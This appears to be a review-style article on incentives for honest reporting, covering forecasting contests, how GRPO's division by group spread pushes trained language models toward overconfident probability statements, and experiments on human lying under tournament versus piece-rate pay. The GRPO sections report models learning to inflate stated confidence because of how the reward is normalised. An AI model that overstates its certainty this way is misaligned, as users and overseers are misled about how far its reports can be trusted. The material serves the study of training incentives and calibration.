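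If both models have a 40 percent chance of being right, a model does better by reporting 0.39, which also wins 60 percent of the time. So a prize for the best score rewards agents for overstating their confidence when they are probably right and understating it when they are probably wrong.

The incentives differ again when forecasters predict a quantity. Witkowski and colleagues consider three forecasters who all know that a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three report the average, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. A forecaster who instead reports slightly below 0.5 wins almost half the time, because the other two share the cases above. Reporting 0 would win only a quarter of the time. A forecaster therefore gains by differing slightly from the others, but does worse with an extreme claim than with an honest one.

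Contestants do act on these incentives. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a data science competition platform, to predict college basketball games. He modelled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues note that the organizer of such a contest gets less accurate forecasts, and that contestants waste effort studying one another.

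### Why a strictly honest contest needs chance

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking a contest's winner from the reports and outcomes can make an honest report strictly better than every other report.

The proof is short when there is only one event. If the other forecasters' reports are held fixed, any report Ann makes has one of four results: she wins whatever happens, she wins only if the event happens, she wins only if it doesn't, or she never wins. Among any five different reports, at least two have the same result. If one of those two is her true belief, the other gives her the same chance of winning, so honesty isn't strictly best. The same argument works with more events because the number of possible results grows but stays finite, while the number of possible reports is infinite.

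The theorem doesn't rule out a contest in which honesty does no worse than lying. For example, if a contest always gives the prize to the same person, nobody has a reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

Witkowski and colleagues therefore draw the winner by lottery. With $n$ forecasters and a proper score $R$ between 0 and 1, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R(p_i,o) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(p_j,o)\right)$$

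The lottery starts everyone with an equal chance of winning, then adjusts each person's chance by the difference that Kilgour and Gerchak use as a payment. The chances are never negative and always sum to 1. Ann's chance of winning rises in direct proportion to her own score, so she does best by reporting honestly, which maximizes her expected score.

The table compares the schemes for Ann, who believes 0.8 while Ben reports 0.9.

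| Ann's report | Expected score | Expected score minus Ben's | Chance of winning, prize for higher score | Chance of winning, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.840 | 0.010 | 20% | 50.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.818 | −0.013 | 80% | 49.4% |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | −0.030 | 80% | 48.5% |

The lottery keeps forecasters honest, but it often chooses the wrong winner. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so in a contest with 100 people even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2 percent of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, under mild conditions, no contest that strictly rewards honesty is better than the lottery at picking the more accurate forecaster.

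A forecasting competition can pick the most accurate forecaster much more reliably when there are many independent events. It runs one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1. Honest reporting remains strictly best if forecasters believe they can't learn anything about the other events from information about one.

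### Ordinary contests with many events

Most real contests add up the scores over all the events and give the prize to the highest total. Monroe and colleagues find that, with enough events, exaggeration more or less stops helping when two forecasters are evenly matched, but still helps when one is far ahead. Many people assume it stops helping in both cases.

Suppose Ann and Ben expect similar totals over 100 events. Ann's score on any one event shifts her total only slightly, and her chance of winning changes almost in proportion to that shift, so maximizing her chance of winning is nearly the same as maximizing her expected score. Monroe and colleagues prove that the gap between each report and the forecaster's true belief shrinks at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the number of events. Having sixteen times as many events therefore halves this bound on the gap. The result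 requires enough uncertainty about the outcomes and the rival's reports, and each forecaster must have between roughly a 20 and 80 percent chance of winning.

A forecaster who is far ahead should understate their confidence. In one example, one forecaster knows whether each event's probability is 0.9 or 0.1, while the others know nothing and report about 0.5. With 32 or more events, the informed forecaster has a better chance of winning by reporting 0.7 instead of 0.9, and 0.3 instead of 0.1, than by staying within about 0.04 of the true probabilities. The moderate reports lower the expected total score but also make it vary less, which protects the lead. Adding more events doesn't make honest reporting the better strategy in this case.

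A forecaster who is behind gains from variance, and so from exaggeration. More events also make it harder for forecasters to stay evenly matched, because small differences in skill add up to large differences in total score. With more than two contestants, even a strong forecaster has to beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect this to bring exaggeration back. They haven't proved this, but it is consistent with winners of real contests having exaggerated.

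### Dividing by a number that depends on the outcome

A seemingly simpler way to turn scores into chances of winning is to divide each forecaster's score by the sum of all the scores. Witkowski and colleagues show that honest reporting is then no longer a forecaster's best strategy.

Suppose Ann believes an event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and Ben always reports 1. If she honestly reports 0.5, she scores 0.75 either way. When the event happens, Ben scores 1, so her chance of winning is 0.75/1.75, or about 43 percent. When it doesn't, Ben scores 0 and she is certain to win. If she reports 0.8 instead, her chance when the event happens rises to 49 percent, and she is still certain to win when it doesn't. Her overall chance rises from 71.4 to 74.5 percent. Any score above zero wins when Ben scores 0, so Ann should tailor her report to the case where the event happens.

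The general problem is a multiplier that differs between outcomes. Suppose a contest multiplies the forecaster's quadratic score by $w_1$ if the event happens and by $w_0$ if it doesn't, and the forecaster can't affect either number. The best report is then

$$p^* = \frac{q\,w_1}{q\,w_1 + (1-q)\,w_0}$$

This equals the true belief $q$ only if $w_1 = w_0$ or the forecaster is already certain.

Witkowski and colleagues give an example with four forecasters, where the reports of two set the multiplier for the other two. Honest reporting would be best if those reports were unrelated to the outcome, but forecasters with some knowledge tend to report higher probabilities for events that then happen. In the example, the best-informed forecaster expects a multiplier of 0.60 if the event happens and 0.448 if it doesn't. If she believes the event has a 0.8 probability, her best report is 0.843.

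### Overconfident predictions from GRPO

GRPO also divides by the spread of a group's scores, which depends on the outcome. Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect of this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* by training models to predict yes-or-no outcomes, with the logarithmic score as the reward.

Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had a hidden rate of yes answers, chosen at random between 0 and 1. The "language model" was only a table of adjustable numbers that produced one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. It had no earlier training that could have made it overconfident.

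In the second, they trained Qwen3-4B on real results from a laboratory technique that reduces the activity of one gene at a time. The model had to state the probability that a given gene would have a strong effect on a particular pattern of activity in the cell. It gave four predictions for each question.

Calibration error here is the gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened, averaged over ten bins of predictions. Accuracy is the share of predictions that fell on the right side of 50 percent.

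| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, artificial data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO (subtracts the others' average) | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO (no comparison within a group) | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

On the artificial data, GRPO led the model to output 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category with a rate below it. If the rates above one half are evenly spread, those events happen about 75 percent of the time, so the model's prediction of 99 percent is about 24 points too high.

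Accuracy doesn't show the damage because a report of 0.99 falls on the same side of 50 percent as an honest 0.6. But the model lost some of its ability to tell a likely event from a very likely one. Given a random question whose answer was yes and another whose answer was no, it gave the first a higher probability 75 percent of the time with GRPO and 82 percent with the other methods, counting ties as half.

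This compares absolute and relative reward more directly than the experiments on gaming do. PPO, RLOO and GRPO without division by the group's standard deviation all produced well-calibrated models, so subtracting a group average neither helped nor hurt calibration. Only the division caused overconfidence. Limiting how far probabilities can move in one round made no difference. In the gene experiment, GRPO's reward on held-out questions began to fall early in training, so a developer who tracked it would have had some warning.

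### Why the spread depends on the outcome

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the model samples a group of two reports, 0.70 and 0.80. Under the quadratic score, they receive 0.91 and 0.96 if the event happens, and 0.51 and 0.36 if it doesn't. The table gives the advantage of the exaggerated report, 0.80.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
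| Mean subtraction | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| With division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

With mean subtraction, the exaggerated report gains a little when the event happens and loses three times as much when it doesn't. It loses on average, so training makes the exaggerated report less likely. Division makes the gain and the loss both equal to 1. Since the event happens more often than not, the exaggerated report now gains on average.

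A proper scoring rule penalizes a confident error more than it rewards a confident correct answer, in the proportion that makes the two balance when the report equals the true probability. If the true probability is 0.7, then under the Brier score, raising a report of 0.7 slightly gains 0.6 per unit if the event happens and loses 1.4 if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, both come to 0.42, so they cancel. When the reports in a group are close together, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large, so the model is pushed up with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3. The same is true when the model reports 0.9, so its reports keep rising towards the maximum.

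For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec write the average advantage of a prediction $\hat p$ as approximately

$$\frac{q\,\bigl(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\bigr)}{\sigma_1+\epsilon} + \frac{(1-q)\,\bigl(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\bigr)}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}$$

Here $q$ is the true probability, and $r(\hat p,1)$ and $r(\hat p,0)$ are the prediction's scores if the event does or doesn't happen. The $\mu$ terms are the model's average scores in those two cases, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the typical spreads of scores within a group. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the two spreads were equal, dividing by them would only rescale the update.

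Early in training, a model may spread its reports evenly between 0 and 1, in which case $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are equal and dividing by them does no harm. Once most reports are above one half, $\sigma_0$ exceeds $\sigma_1$, because scores vary more when the answer is wrong than when it is right. Dividing by the larger $\sigma_0$ weakens the penalty for confident errors.

The formula for unequal multipliers, with $w_1 = 1/\sigma_1$ and $w_0 = 1/\sigma_0$, shows roughly how large this effect is. When the true probability is 0.7 and the reports cluster closely around 0.7, $\sigma_0$ is about 2.3 times $\sigma_1$, so the update favours a report of about 0.845. Once the reports cluster around 0.845, the ratio is about 5.4, and the favoured report rises to about 0.93. Bereket and Leskovec describe the same feedback loop and calculate similar biases for the quadratic score, though they didn't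 train a model with it.

### When a model rates its own answers

In these experiments, every prediction in a group was about the same event, so the whole group shared one outcome. When a model instead states how likely its own answers are to be right, a group can contain both right and wrong answers. Both are then rescaled by the same divisor, which should weaken the distortion.

Groups in which every answer is right are still a problem. The answer with the highest stated confidence scores best in these groups, and dividing by the spread of the group's scores makes even a tiny lead count as much as a large one. If a model is right 70 percent of the time on a question, about 6 percent of groups of eight are entirely right and fewer than 0.01 percent are entirely wrong. The strongest updates to confidence therefore raise it far more often than they lower it.

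*EmoCaliber* (2025) reports overconfidence of this kind in a model that interprets the emotions in images and states its confidence. Standard GRPO produced confidence reports heavily concentrated above 0.9, even though the reward was meant to improve calibration. After the developers removed the division and switched to a log-likelihood reward, the model became well calibrated. They describe the two changes together, so it's unclear how much each contributed, but the failure and the remedy both match Bereket and Leskovec's results.

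### Questions with more than two outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. They train a language model to search dated news articles and give a probability for each outcome of a future event. Suppose the evidence supports a probability $q(k)$ for outcome $k$, and let $\sigma_k$ be the spread of the model's scores if $k$ happens. With very large groups, dividing by the spread has the same effect on the update as replacing the honest target $q$ with

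$$\tilde q(k) = \frac{q(k)/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q(j)/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)}$$

The distorted target equals the honest one only if all the spreads are equal. With two outcomes, the distorted target reduces to the formula for unequal multipliers.

Ye and colleagues point out that the distortion needn't be overconfidence. Suppose the honest probabilities of three outcomes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and ignore $\epsilon$.

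| Spreads of the scores | Distorted target |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.67, 0.20, 0.13 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 |

In the top row, the most likely outcome has the smallest spread, and the target becomes more extreme. In the bottom row, it has the largest spread, so the target becomes flatter and even peaks at a different outcome. Ye and colleagues prove that the target never becomes less concentrated if no outcome has a larger spread than a less likely one.

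The formula describes one update from a given policy and a fixed set of evidence. The spreads change as the model learns, so the distorted target also changes during training. In practice, the 16 attempts in a group may also retrieve different articles, which the proof doesn't cover.

Ye and colleagues tested the prediction with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. They trained it with the quadratic score and with the logarithmic score, each with and without division. After 39 training steps, they compared the models on 3,188 forecasts. The quadratic loss is the sum of squared errors over all outcomes, so lower is better and the worst value is 2. For the logarithmic score, higher is better.

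| Training reward | Quadratic loss, with division | Quadratic loss, without | Log score, with division | Log score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.763 | 0.673 | −2.005 | −1.515 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 | −2.127 | −1.542 |

Under both rewards, division worsened both the score used in training and the one that wasn't. It didn't significantly change how often the model gave the right outcome the highest probability. Most of the damage was to reliability, meaning how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. In these runs, the distortion was toward overconfidence.

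The comparison under the quadratic reward overstates the effect on honesty. That model gave 121 unusable answers with division and 3 without it, and each unusable answer got the worst possible score. Leaving those answers out cuts the gap in quadratic loss from 0.09 to about 0.04. Under the logarithmic reward, unusable answers were rare with or without division, and the gap stays at about 0.09.

### Which operations preserve honesty

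Honest reporting remains the best strategy when an agent's payoff is its own proper score multiplied by a positive number that is the same for every outcome, plus a term that its report can't affect. Subtracting the other agents' average score meets this condition. So does subtracting the whole group's average, which multiplies the agent's own score by $1 - 1/G$, where $G$ is the group size.

Rank schemes don't make honest confidence reports the best strategy. When several outputs predict the same event, the highest report ranks first if the event happens and last if it doesn't. If advantages run from 2 for first place to −2 for last, and the event has a probability of 0.7, the highest report gets $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.8$ on average, whether the reports are near 0.5 or near 0.95. A rank scheme should therefore push confidence to the extremes, as GRPO does, but none of these experiments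 trained confidence reports on ranks.

| Operation on proper scores | Effect on the agent's own score | Is honesty still best? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the others' average | None | Yes |
| Subtract the whole group's average | Multiplies it by $1-1/G$ | Yes |
| Draw the winner by the lottery above | Multiplies it by $1/n$ | Yes |
| Divide by the sum of all scores | Divisor depends on the outcome | No |
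| Divide by the group's spread | Divisor depends on the outcome | Only if the spreads are equal |
| Convert to ranks | Only the order counts | No |
| Give a prize for the highest total | Only first place counts | Approximately, for two evenly matched forecasters and many events |

Division is harmless if the divisor doesn't depend on the outcome. Some training programs divide by the spread of rewards across a whole batch of questions. The outcome of any one question barely changes that spread, so dividing by it should distort confidence reports much less than dividing by the spread within each group.

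## Misreporting one's own performance in tournaments

Much reported work is never tested by later events, as forecasts are. Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, give the examples of lawyers who bill for the hours they report and repair technicians who charge for the faults they diagnose themselves. Firms still pay people based on such reports, and many do so by comparing one person's report with another's. Economists have worked out how this comparison affects effort, and the same algebra shows how it affects lying.

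### Why employers compare workers

Suppose two salespeople each lose 30 sales to a recession. Under a piece rate, both earn less, although neither worked less. The difference between their sales stays the same, so the recession doesn't affect pay based on that difference. The economist Bengt Holmström generalized this argument, saying that comparing workers is useful to the extent that other workers' results provide information about luck that affects everyone.

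Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, quantify how comparing workers filters out shared luck. If each worker's own luck has variance $\sigma^2$ and the shared luck has variance $\sigma_\eta^2$, a piece rate exposes the worker to a variance of $\sigma^2 + \sigma_\eta^2$. Comparing two workers cancels the shared luck but adds the rival's own luck, giving a variance of $2\sigma^2$. The comparison is therefore less noisy only if the shared luck varies more than each worker's own. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* reports a similar result for workers who dislike risk. The best individual contracts outperform the best tournament when there is no shared shock, but the tournament does better when the shared shock is variable enough.

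Lazear and Rosen treat a supervisor's bias as shared luck if it affects everyone equally. If the supervisor marks all the staff ten points too high, nobody's rank changes. The argument that inflation cancels out is sound in this case, but it doesn't cover a worker who inflates only one report.

A second attraction of tournaments is that the employer needs to know only who did better. Lazear and Rosen suggest this is why firms pay salespeople, whose output is easy to count, by piece rate, but have executives compete for promotion. A vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president. The person's skills haven't tripled, but the prospect of that salary has motivated every vice-president for years.

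Fixed tournament prizes also let the employer know the wage bill in advance. If everyone on a piece rate overstates output by a tenth, the firm pays a tenth more, but fixed prizes cost the same however much people exaggerate. Cadsby and colleagues point out that a lie in a tournament harms the other workers. The firm then has less reason to look for lies, although false figures can still disrupt its planning and lead it to promote the wrong person.

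### Effort and misreporting in one model

Lazear and Rosen's model has no lying in it, but adding it takes one more term. Two workers each choose an effort, which produces $e$ units of real output, and an amount $m$ of misreported output. Worker $i$'s measured result is

$$q_i = e_i + m_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is luck. Effort has a cost $C(e)$. Misreporting has a cost $K(m)$, which includes a bad conscience and the trouble of making the figures look right. The worker with the higher result gets $W$ more than the other.

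Worker 1 wins if $e_1 + m_1 - e_2 - m_2$ exceeds $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$, the rival's advantage in luck. Let $g$ be the probability density of that advantage. A small increase in worker 1's result then raises the chance of winning by $g$ times the increase. If the workers are alike, they make the same choices, the left-hand side is zero, and the density that matters is $g(0)$, the density at a tie. Each worker raises effort and misreporting until the marginal cost of each equals the marginal gain:

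$$C'(e) = W g(0), \qquad K'(m) = W g(0)$$

The first equation is Lazear and Rosen's. Under a piece rate of $b$ per unit, the corresponding conditions are

$$C'(e) = b, \qquad K'(m) = b$$

An employer who wants the same effort from a tournament as from the piece rate has to set $W g(0) = b$. This also makes $K'(m)$ the same, so workers misreport exactly as much as they do under the piece rate.

Suppose luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 units, so that $g(0)$ is about 0.028. The prize gap must then be about €71 to match a piece rate of €2. With $C(e) = e^2/20$ and $K(m) = m^2/4$, each worker on average produces 20 units and reports 24.

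| Per worker | Piece rate of €2 | Prize gap of €71 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one more real unit | €2 | €2 |
| Gain from one more false unit | €2 | €2 |
| Real output | 20 | 20 |
| Misreported output | 4 | 4 |
| What the false units cost the employer | €8 | €0 |
| What the worker nets from lying when both lie | €4 | −€4 |

The schemes differ in the last two rows. Under the piece rate, the worker collects €8 for the false units and bears discomfort worth €4. In the tournament, the lies cancel out but each worker still bears the €4, so they face the same prisoner's dilemma as two self-grading agents who risk a small penalty for lying.

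If luck is normally distributed, $g(0)$ is about $0.28/\sigma$. For a fixed prize gap, the gain from a false unit is therefore inversely proportional to the spread of luck, just as GRPO makes it inversely proportional to the spread of rewards. If the standard deviation were 8 instead of 10, a gap of €57 would produce the same 20 units of work and the same 4 of misreporting. An employer who left the gap at €71 would be offering €2.50 for each unit of work or misreporting. However, Lazear and Rosen find that a stable outcome of this kind exists only if luck plays a large enough part.

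The employer might not want the same effort under both schemes. Lazear and Rosen calculate the best pay for workers who dislike risk. In one of their examples, a unit is worth 1 to the employer, and an extra unit earns the worker about 0.81 under the best piece rate but only 0.57 under the best tournament, because the prizes are a large gamble. The tournament would then encourage less lying as well as less work. But if we add shared luck with three times the variance of each worker's own luck, then by their formula the best piece rate falls to about 0.51, while the tournament stays at 0.57 because shared luck doesn't affect who wins. The employer can then offer stronger incentives with a tournament than with a piece rate, which also gives workers more reason to report false units.

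### Changing the assumptions

In the model, a false unit raises the measure as much as a real one. If it counts for only half as much, its value halves under both schemes and the equality still holds. A ceiling on reports is a more serious problem for the model. Someone who intends to claim the maximum anyway gains nothing from real work, so lying replaces effort instead of adding to it. The self-grades in Africa and Ting's experiment had such a ceiling.

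Economists who study crime weigh a cheat's gain against the chance of being caught and the penalty. Suppose spot checks expose one lie in ten, and exposed workers get the loser's prize. Against an honest rival, misreporting 4 units raises the chance of winning from 50 to 61 percent, which is worth about €8, or €4 after subtracting the discomfort of lying. But the liar now has a one-in-ten chance of forfeiting a 61 percent chance at €71, an expected loss of about €4.30, so lying leaves the worker slightly worse off.

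If a piece-rate employer makes the same checks and refuses to pay for the false units it finds, a false unit is still worth €1.80, and misreporting falls only from 4 units to 3.6. The tournament deters misreporting better because of its penalty, and a piece-rate employer who withheld the liar's whole pay of €48 would deter it just as well. Comparing workers does add a rival who stands to gain from exposing the liar.

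Cadsby and colleagues suggest that auditing the largest claims would limit lying effectively under a piece rate or a tournament, where bigger claims earn more. It would work badly when people are paid for reaching a fixed target, since nobody needs to claim much more than the target. They also describe a field experiment by Nagin and co-authors at a telephone fundraising company. When the company monitored less, some employees cheated more and others didn't, so fear of detection had restrained only some of them.

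**Unequal workers.** If one worker is 20 units ahead before any lying, a small change in either report rarely affects who wins. The gain from reporting one more unit falls from €2 to about €0.74 for both workers, whether the unit is real or false. If the workers differ only in how much they mind lying, the one who minds less is more likely to win. A worker who misreports 4 units beats an equally productive honest one 61 percent of the time. A piece rate also overpays the liar, but it doesn't reduce the honest worker's pay.

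Adding contestants weakens the incentive to lie, but it also weakens the incentive to work. With a single prize and normally distributed luck, the gain from a unit of effort or exaggeration is about $0.28\,W/\sigma$ for two workers, $0.26\,W/\sigma$ for four and $0.21\,W/\sigma$ for six. Both incentives are therefore about a quarter weaker for each person in a six-person tournament than in a two-person tournament with the same prize gap.

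The model's workers choose how much to misreport, $m$, before they know how lucky they will be, but real employees often see the week's total first. If both workers misreport 4 units regardless, a false unit is worth €2.83 to a worker whose report equals the rival's average, but only €0.38 to one whose report is 20 units below it. The average over all degrees of luck is still €2. A small lie gains little for the worker who is far behind, but claiming 20 more units would raise that worker's chance of winning from about 2 to 50 percent. Whether anyone tells such a large lie depends on how fast the discomfort of lying grows with the size of the lie, which only experiments can show.

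### Experiments in which a lie earned more in the tournament

Most experiments find more lying under tournament pay than under a piece rate, but in most of them a lie was also worth more money in the tournament.

Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, gave 119 students sheets of 20 number grids and asked them to find two numbers in each grid that add up to 10. Only half the grids had a solution. After five minutes, the students put their sheets in a box and reported how many grids they had solved. They did this once for 1 Australian dollar per reported grid and once in a tournament, where the student who reported more grids than a randomly chosen partner got 2 dollars per reported grid and the partner got nothing. The researchers later matched the sheets to the reports.

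Under the piece rate, 45 percent of students overstated their results, compared with 63 percent in the tournament, and the average overstatement rose from 3.3 grids to 4.2. Students also solved fewer grids in the tournament, as the model predicts once lying starts to displace work. Those who did the tournament first also lied more under the piece rate, so the habit seems to have carried over.

The two schemes pay about the same on average, but a lie can add more to a student's expected pay in the tournament. For a student who would report 8 grids, claiming a ninth adds 1 dollar under the piece rate. In the tournament, if the false claim also raises the student's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, expected pay rises by 1.90 dollars, from 8 dollars to 9.90.

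Faravelli and colleagues then let the students choose a scheme for a third round. Of those who had lied in both earlier rounds, 40 percent chose the tournament, compared with 24 percent of those who had never lied. No student who cited others' dishonesty as a reason for their choice picked the tournament. So a tournament can attract more liars than a piece rate even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Lazear and Rosen describe a similar problem with ability, in which weaker workers want to join tournaments meant for the best.

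Benistant, Galeotti and Villeval (2021), in *The Distinct Impact of Information and Incentives on Cheating*, removed differences in skill from the comparison by having 356 people in Lyon roll a die in private 24 times and report each result as 0, 1 or 2 points. Honest reports would average 1.00. Each point paid €0.18 under the piece rate. In the tournament, each point paid €0.36 to the person with the higher total and nothing to the other. In a third version, the rival's rolls went straight into the computer, so the rival couldn't lie. Some participants saw the other person's reports after every roll, and the rest saw them only at the end.

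| Scheme | Average report, seen at the end | Average report, seen after every roll | Claimed 2 points every time, seen at the end | Claimed 2 points every time, seen after every roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 1.22 | 1.34 | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| Tournament | 1.55 | 1.51 | 27.3% | 10.2% |
| Tournament, rival can't lie | 1.32 | 1.32 | 6.9% | 9.7% |

If both players in the tournament are honest, each expects 24 points, and one false point raises the chance of winning by about 7 percentage points. That makes a false point worth about €0.80, more than four times its value under the piece rate. Inflation only about doubled, so lying rose far less than the gain from it. Benistant and colleagues cite earlier work in which multiplying the gain by 50 didn't increase lying, as long as people feared that others would see them as liars.

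When the rival couldn't lie, inflation fell back to its level under the piece rate, although a false point was still worth several times as much. This may be partly because a few false points are enough to put a player ahead of an honest rival, and partly because people lie to protect themselves from a rival they suspect of lying. But the evidence is mixed. Dannenberg and Khachatryan (2020) found no significant difference between tournaments in which one player could lie and those in which both could, according to a review by Dato, Feess and Nieken.

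The same review covers two older experiments. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer (2010) had people solve mazes and report their own totals, either for a piece rate or in groups of six where only the highest report earned anything. Overall cheating didn't differ significantly, but weak performers cheated more in the tournament, which fits the worker who is far behind and needs a big lie. Belot and Schröder (2013) had people identify euro coins, with a €50 prize for the best of four, and the tournament produced more work and more lying. The reviewers think the size of the prize and the number of contestants may explain why the results differ.

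*Honesty in tournaments* (Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2014) had pairs of players compete for prizes by reporting private die rolls, and found that people were more honest when the gap between the prizes was small. The model predicts this because the gain from a lie is proportional to the prize gap, $W$.

The other comes from Cadsby and colleagues, who added a fixed target to the comparison. Their 158 students made words from jumbled letters in seven one-minute rounds. One group earned 40 cents a word. A second earned $3.60 for each round with at least nine words, and a third earned the same amount for each round they finished in the top 15 percent. Other students marked the work, but each student decided their own final total.

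| Scheme | Real words per person | Overclaimed words per person | Share who overclaimed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 41.6 | 1.52 | 33% |
| Fixed target | 43.8 | 4.34 | 54% |
| Tournament | 42.4 | 1.58 | 32% |

The tournament produced no more lying than the piece rate, and the target produced nearly three times as much. A fixed target is an absolute reward, because nobody else's result affects it, so this counts against any simple ranking of absolute and relative pay. A student with eight words knew that one false word would earn $3.60 under the target. Under the piece rate it earned 40 cents, and in the tournament its value depended on rivals' totals, which the student couldn't see. Students were also more likely to lie the closer they were to the target.

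A few very dishonest people strongly affect the averages. One student made 38 of the 79 false claims under the piece rate, and without that student the average would have been 0.8. One student in the tournament also made well over a third of the false claims in that group. With about 50 people in each group, the near-tie between the piece rate and the tournament is weak evidence that the two are equal. The higher average under the target is more convincing because more people also lied under it.

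### Holding the gain from a lie constant

To test whether competition itself makes people lie, an experiment has to pay the same for a lie with and without a rival. Dato, Feess and Nieken (2024) ran such an experiment in *Lying in competitive environments*. About 800 people rolled a die once at home and reported the result online. A roll of 5 or 6 counted as high and anything else as low, so honest people would report high a third of the time. The two possible bonuses were £1.20 and £0.20.

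In the contest, two people each reported high or low. A high report won the larger bonus over a low one, and a random draw settled ties. Reporting high instead of low always raised the chance of winning the larger bonus by 50 percentage points, from 50 to 100 percent if the rival reported low and from 0 to 50 percent if the rival reported high. A lie therefore raised expected earnings by 50 pence whatever the rival did, so guesses about the rival's honesty didn't change the financial incentive to lie.

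In the individual condition, a random draw replaced the rival. The draw counted as a high report 55 percent of the time and a low one 45 percent, matching the proportions among the first 100 people in the contest. The bystander condition was the same except that a second person, who didn't roll or report anything, got whichever bonus the first person didn't. A lie therefore cost someone else 50 pence on average, as in the contest, but the two people weren't competing.

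| Condition | Is there a rival? | Does a lie cost someone else? | Reported high | Implied share of low rollers who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | Yes | Yes | 57.4% | 36% |
| Individual | No | No | 53.9% | 31% |
| Bystander | No | Yes | 49.6% | 24% |

The last column is based on the assumption that everyone with a high roll reported it. If so, all high reports above 33.3 percent came from the two thirds of people with low rolls.

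Dato and colleagues use a short model to separate the motives. Let $\Delta u$ be the value of the larger bonus over the smaller one, $\hat u$ the extra pleasure of beating a rival, and $\phi$ the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person gives to someone else's payoff. Each person also has a private cost of lying, $c$. Since a lie raises the chance of the larger bonus by one half, a person with a low roll lies if $c$ is below

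$$\frac{\Delta u}{2} \;\text{(individual)}, \qquad (1-\phi)\frac{\Delta u}{2} \;\text{(bystander)}, \qquad (1-\phi)\frac{\Delta u + \hat u}{2} \;\text{(contest)}$$

The bystander condition differs from the individual one only in $\phi$, so the drop from 53.9 to 49.6 percent measures concern for the person who loses. The contest differs from the bystander condition only in $\hat u$, so the rise from 49.6 to 57.4 percent measures the desire to win. If $\Delta u = 1$, $\hat u = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.5 in the individual condition, 0.4 in the bystander condition and 0.6 in the contest, so the contest produces the most lying. With the same $\Delta u$ and $\hat u$ but $\phi$ above one third, concern for the other person outweighs the desire to win, and the contest produces less lying than the individual condition.

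The desire to win has better support than the concern for others. The difference between the contest and bystander conditions was at first only marginally significant ($p = 0.073$). The sample was also open to question, because the researchers excluded 97 people who twice failed a comprehension question, which wasn't the exclusion rule they had preregistered. But they repeated the comparison in 2024 with new participants. This time a real report from an earlier contestant replaced the random draw in the bystander condition, so that participants had to think about another person's honesty just as they would in the contest. High reports made up 61.8 percent of the total in the contest and 52.6 percent with a bystander. Across both rounds, the figures are 59.5 and 51.1 percent ($p = 0.007$). The drop in high reports caused by harming a bystander was not significant.

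For an employer, the most useful comparison is between the contest and the individual condition. The difference is 3.5 percentage points, but with samples of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to 12 points. So when the money is equal, there is no clear sign that competing makes people lie more, and none that it makes them lie less. The effort-and-misreporting model predicts this result, though in people it depends on two opposing motives.

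Dato and colleagues argue that their design probably understates the desire to win. People care more about beating someone at a task that takes skill than at rolling a die, and they feel little rivalry with anonymous strangers online. By the same reasoning, the design may also understate people's reluctance to lie, which may be stronger in front of colleagues.

### Forty-five designs at once

Individual experiments disagree so much that their designs may matter as much as the question. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Competition and moral behavior*. They asked independent research teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran 45 of the designs at the same time, randomly assigning 18,123 participants to them.

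Competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. By convention, even 0.2 counts as small. The results varied between designs much more than chance would explain. The estimate from a randomly chosen design could easily fall anywhere between −0.48 and +0.31, so a single study isn't enough to tell whether competition makes behaviour better or worse.

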